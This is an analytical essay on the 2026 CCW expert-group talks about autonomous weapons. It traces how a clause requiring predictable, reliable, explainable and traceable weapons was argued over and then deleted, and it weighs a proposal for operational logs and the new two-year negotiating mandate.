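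| 4–5 September | Adopted report | Absent |

Under the version of the clause that delegates discussed on 2 September, states should ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner, and that the weapons' functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. Norway pointed out that the word "should" made the whole clause a recommendation.

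### Pakistan's case for the four concepts

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. Another paragraph required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can do that only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). Other paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigations. Pakistan argued that neither is possible after an attack without traceability and explainability, and called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between control and accountability.

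The argument about investigations is strong, because nobody could have explained the strike in the harvester case if the munition's chip had burned. The argument about accountability is overstated, because a commander who had signed an order that stated the risk would be accountable for the attack even without a technical record.

Turkey also said the law was not fully settled on which individual bears criminal responsibility when a weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention, so it wanted softer wording on individual accountability. The chair replied that the text included terms such as traceability precisely because of this difficulty. He was right that better records would help a court, but even with a perfect log of the attack on the harvester, a court would still have to decide whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

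### Objections to the clause

Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how to apply them. It offered to help define the terms but could not accept them undefined. The United Arab Emirates also said the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition, although it supported predictability and reliability as aims. India objected to "explainable" and "traceable" because it did not know what they would require of a weapon's designers.

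Norway replied that nobody ever settles every interpretation of a concept, and that the group was only proposing elements for later work. This is a fair answer, and states accept vague terms when they want to. Russia itself told a later meeting that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes. But the complaint had some substance, because the delegates were using "traceable" in different senses.

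The United States objected that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It was willing to work with some of the ideas if the text tied them to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its proposed rewrite would have had states test the weapons' reliability so that people could use them lawfully, and it left out the other three concepts. (It also complained that the phrase "life cycle" anthropomorphised the weapons.)

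Predictability is easy to connect to existing law. Switzerland asked how an army could assess collateral damage if it could not predict a weapon's effects. Traceability is harder to connect to the rules on attacks, because reading a log afterward does not help the people the weapon has already hit. It fits more naturally with the duty to investigate, but the United States also objected to the paragraph on investigations, saying it turned a good practice into an obligation.

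Ireland and the ICRC replied more generally that the convention's protocol on mines already contains technical requirements that go beyond the general law of war, such as limits on how many mines may fail to switch themselves off. If the parties could set engineering standards for mines, they could presumably also recommend that a munition carry a recorder.

Turkey's objection to the clause itself was narrower. It said absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and that without the word "adequately" the clause might seem to require a guarantee. France, Singapore, Australia and Japan also wanted a qualifier, and Pakistan said the next day that it was not asking for absolute predictability. This dispute should have been easy to resolve, although "adequately" would have let each army decide how many wrong targets to accept.

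The table summarises what several states wanted on 2 September:

| State | Reliable | Predictable | Explainable | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | Keep | Add "adequately" | Add "adequately" | Add "adequately" |
| United Kingdom | Keep | Add "sufficiently" | Keep | Preferably drop |
| India | Keep, with a qualifier | Keep, with a qualifier | Reservations | Reservations |
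| Israel | Keep | Add "sufficiently", and only for targeting functions | Delete | Delete |
| United States | Keep, as something to test | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| China | No objection | Delete | Delete | Delete |

China's reason was that the text should not interfere too deeply in national affairs. More than a dozen states spoke in favour of keeping traceability in some form, but under the consensus rule their number did not matter. No state in the table objected to reliability that day, so it looked like the concept most likely to survive.

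### What Britain meant by "traceable"

That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that traceability is "generally not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker". It said the term usually concerns reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. This is the technical sense of traceability, while Pakistan was relying on the term to support individual accountability.

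Britain is right about how engineers use the word, and the Pentagon's definition of "traceable" is similar. But Britain then suggested that the text could refer simply to explainability, because the two ideas are closely related. A munition can have one property without the other. If engineers understood its classifier well enough to explain any decision, but the munition kept no log, they could describe why it might mistake a harvester for a gun, but not whether it did so at 3:04 p.m. Another munition might preserve every image and score while nobody could explain how its neural network turned one into the other. An investigator would want both properties, but if only one were available, a log would be more useful, because other experts could rerun the software later.

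The British reading also weakens the objection that "traceable" had no meaning. Britain called the term widely used, and Ireland said the concepts were well known across several disciplines. Russia asked for definitions on 2 September, and the next day a speaker from Nottingham University offered one for each concept, defining traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". But the university was only an observer, the talks had little more than a day left, and no state took up its definitions when the group discussed the clause later that afternoon.

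Those definitions would not have satisfied everyone who wanted the clause, because they cover the weapon's inputs and outputs but not what the commander knew when she launched it.

### A proposal to keep logs

Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) had already suggested avoiding the dispute over terms by writing what each concept requires into other parts of the text, instead of listing four labels in one clause. They thought the draft already did this for three of the four concepts. It prohibited weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate (predictability), and it called for testing (reliability) and for weapons that people can understand (explainability). Traceability was the least represented, so they proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, calling on states to keep operational logs or similar records "sufficient to enable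 them to recount and review" how the weapons functioned.

This sentence is better than the clause it was meant to support, because an engineer can design a recorder to meet it and an auditor can test the recorder by asking the army to reconstruct a practice attack. If the army cannot say which software version was running or what score the target received, its records are insufficient. The sentence also answers India's question about what traceability would require of designers, without using the disputed word.

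The clause would still have left large gaps. The records concern how the weapon functioned, so a state could keep them in full without recording who approved the desert tests or what the commander had learned about farm machinery. The clause sets no retention period and does not protect the log against tampering. The word "them" refers to the states, so the army that launched the munition would review its own log, and the driver's family would have no right to see it. The clause also does not address the warhead destroying the recorder, so a state could argue that it had to retain only whatever survived.

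The proposal also moved traceability from one disputed paragraph to another. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it considered interference in states' internal affairs. The United States, China and Turkey wanted to change the paragraph's "must" to "should".

The chair thanked the university for showing where the concepts appeared elsewhere in the text. The next morning he circulated a revised draft that shortened the paragraph instead of adding to it. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that it now contained only what was essential, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The draft no longer included the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action. The British delegate noticed that the sentence now seemed to lack an object, since it required mechanisms for incidents without specifying what they should do. No state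 asked for the log-keeping sentence when the group discussed the paragraph that afternoon.

India had reservations about "traceable" but made its own proposal about "tracing". It wanted states to trace weapons and keep records of them throughout their life cycle, to stop terrorists and other armed groups from acquiring them. This kind of tracing, like following a rifle by its serial number, would help investigators such as the UN Panel in Libya, who had to establish where weapons came from, but it would not explain an attack. In shorter wording offered on 3 September, India asked states to prevent diversion, theft and illicit acquisition, and no longer mentioned records.

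### The last two days

In the revised draft, the chair dropped "explainable" to try to save the disputed clause. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey welcomed the return of "adequately" but pointed out that the chair had moved "predictable" to the other half of the sentence, where "adequately" no longer applied to it. The United States preferred to delete the clause and said that keeping the concepts would take "quite a bit more work". Israel also supported deleting it and singled out "traceable".

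Pakistan repeated that it could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could develop them. Peru, which regretted the loss of "explainable", said it would ask to restore the word if others reopened the clause. With six more speakers waiting, the chair put the clause aside for further work.

The group held no formal session on the morning of 4 September. That afternoon the chair announced that he would "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and sent the parties to another room to finish the report. He later gave 4 September as the date of adoption, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. It also says the final version of the report contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

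The deletion also removed reliability, although the United States had offered wording that included it. The formal sessions don't show who insisted on the final deletion, so identifying them would require accounts from people who were in the room. Human Rights Watch blames states "including Russia and the United States" for weakening the report in general. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name them. Most likely, the whole clause was deleted because that was quicker than negotiating each word with a few hours left.

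### What remained in the report

The chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory committee the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records his summary. The table compares the December draft with what the later debates and summaries reveal about the same subjects:

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
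| Human control | Human judgement and control needed to comply with international law | Kept, but limited to the law of armed conflict |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentions it |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the weapon without human intervention | Apparently kept, since Turkey stated its interpretation of it on the last day |
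| Training | Staff should understand the weapon's limits in the expected conditions | Still in the draft of 3 September, when no state asked to delete it |
| Investigation | States must have effective ways to investigate, report and act | Reduced by 3 September to "effective internal mechanisms" |
| Design and development | States must apply the rules there too | References removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Removed on 3 September |

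The December text referred to "human judgement and control". By the last day Turkey was referring to "control and human judgment", and the Nottingham speaker had complained that the draft no longer put "human" before "control". A government could argue that the new wording lets software exercise the control as long as a person exercises the judgement. That argument would probably fail, because the draft of 3 September still recognised control as something human beings exercise, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

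Even the December wording on deactivation was weak. It let states choose between a way to switch the weapon off in time and an automatic mechanism such as self-destruction, and it set no maximum failure rate. The munition that hit the harvester could have met the requirement with a ninety-minute timer.

The provision on training could have done more for the driver. If the commander had been taught the munition's limits "in the anticipated circumstances of their use", as the December text put it, her training would have had to cover its limits on farmland in August.

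Losing the references to design and development matters for traceability because nearly everything that went wrong with the munition, from the training pictures to the desert tests, happened before the commander received it. Brazil called design the most critical phase for making sure states can follow the rules later. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph as redundant, and Pakistan answered that the parties could accept a little redundancy.

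The report's description of an autonomous weapon may make investigations easier. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before adoption that the group understood the description to depend on what a system "is capable of doing", regardless of the main function its designers intended. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a category such as self-propelled artillery. On that reading, investigators could use the Kargu-2's software to determine whether the drone was an autonomous weapon, but not who or what chose the target in a particular attack in Libya.

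Turkey also put on record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The report is unlikely to help outside investigators who want to rerun a weapon's software.

### What the Red Cross had wanted

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, urged the parties to preserve the draft as a baseline. It treated the clause on the four concepts as a counterpart to the prohibition on using weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's view, the two together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Without the clause, an army still has to anticipate a weapon's effects, but the text no longer names the properties that would make this possible.

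The ICRC's list of essential elements also included the paragraph on human control, the detailed measures under it and realistic testing. The ICRC wanted to add two rules to the draft, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December text had contained a similar restriction to "military objects".

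Neither addition would have saved the harvester's driver, because the munition's target profile was already limited to artillery, which is military by nature. The restriction addresses objects whose use changes, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. The testing requirement and the deleted clause were more relevant to misclassification.

The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch thought the same of the weaker text that the group adopted. Both organisations wanted negotiations to begin soon, which gave them a reason to judge the gaps in these texts leniently.

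### Two more years

The group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how to continue. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* gives the conference dates as 16–20 November. Support for negotiations was growing before the conference. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By September, there were 70, or 55% of the parties, along with six states outside the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News.

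The two larger figures measure different things, because a state that votes for a General Assembly resolution has not necessarily said that it will negotiate on this text. Neither majority could force the conference to act, because the consensus rule applied there too. In September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and Turkey had said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria warned that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing.

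The conference agreed on a compromise, A News reports. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. She also acknowledged its limits, since the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The Swiss president of the conference stressed that after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had moved to drafting an instrument. The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one immediately.

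Both readings are reasonable. To "develop an instrument" is a stronger task than to formulate elements, but a state that opposes binding rules can take part for two years and then recommend a declaration. The new mandate at least gives traceability a second chance, because the parties adopted the elements without prejudice to later discussions. Judging by the September debate, a sentence about keeping operational logs would probably stand a better chance than the word "traceable", but this time a government would have to propose it.
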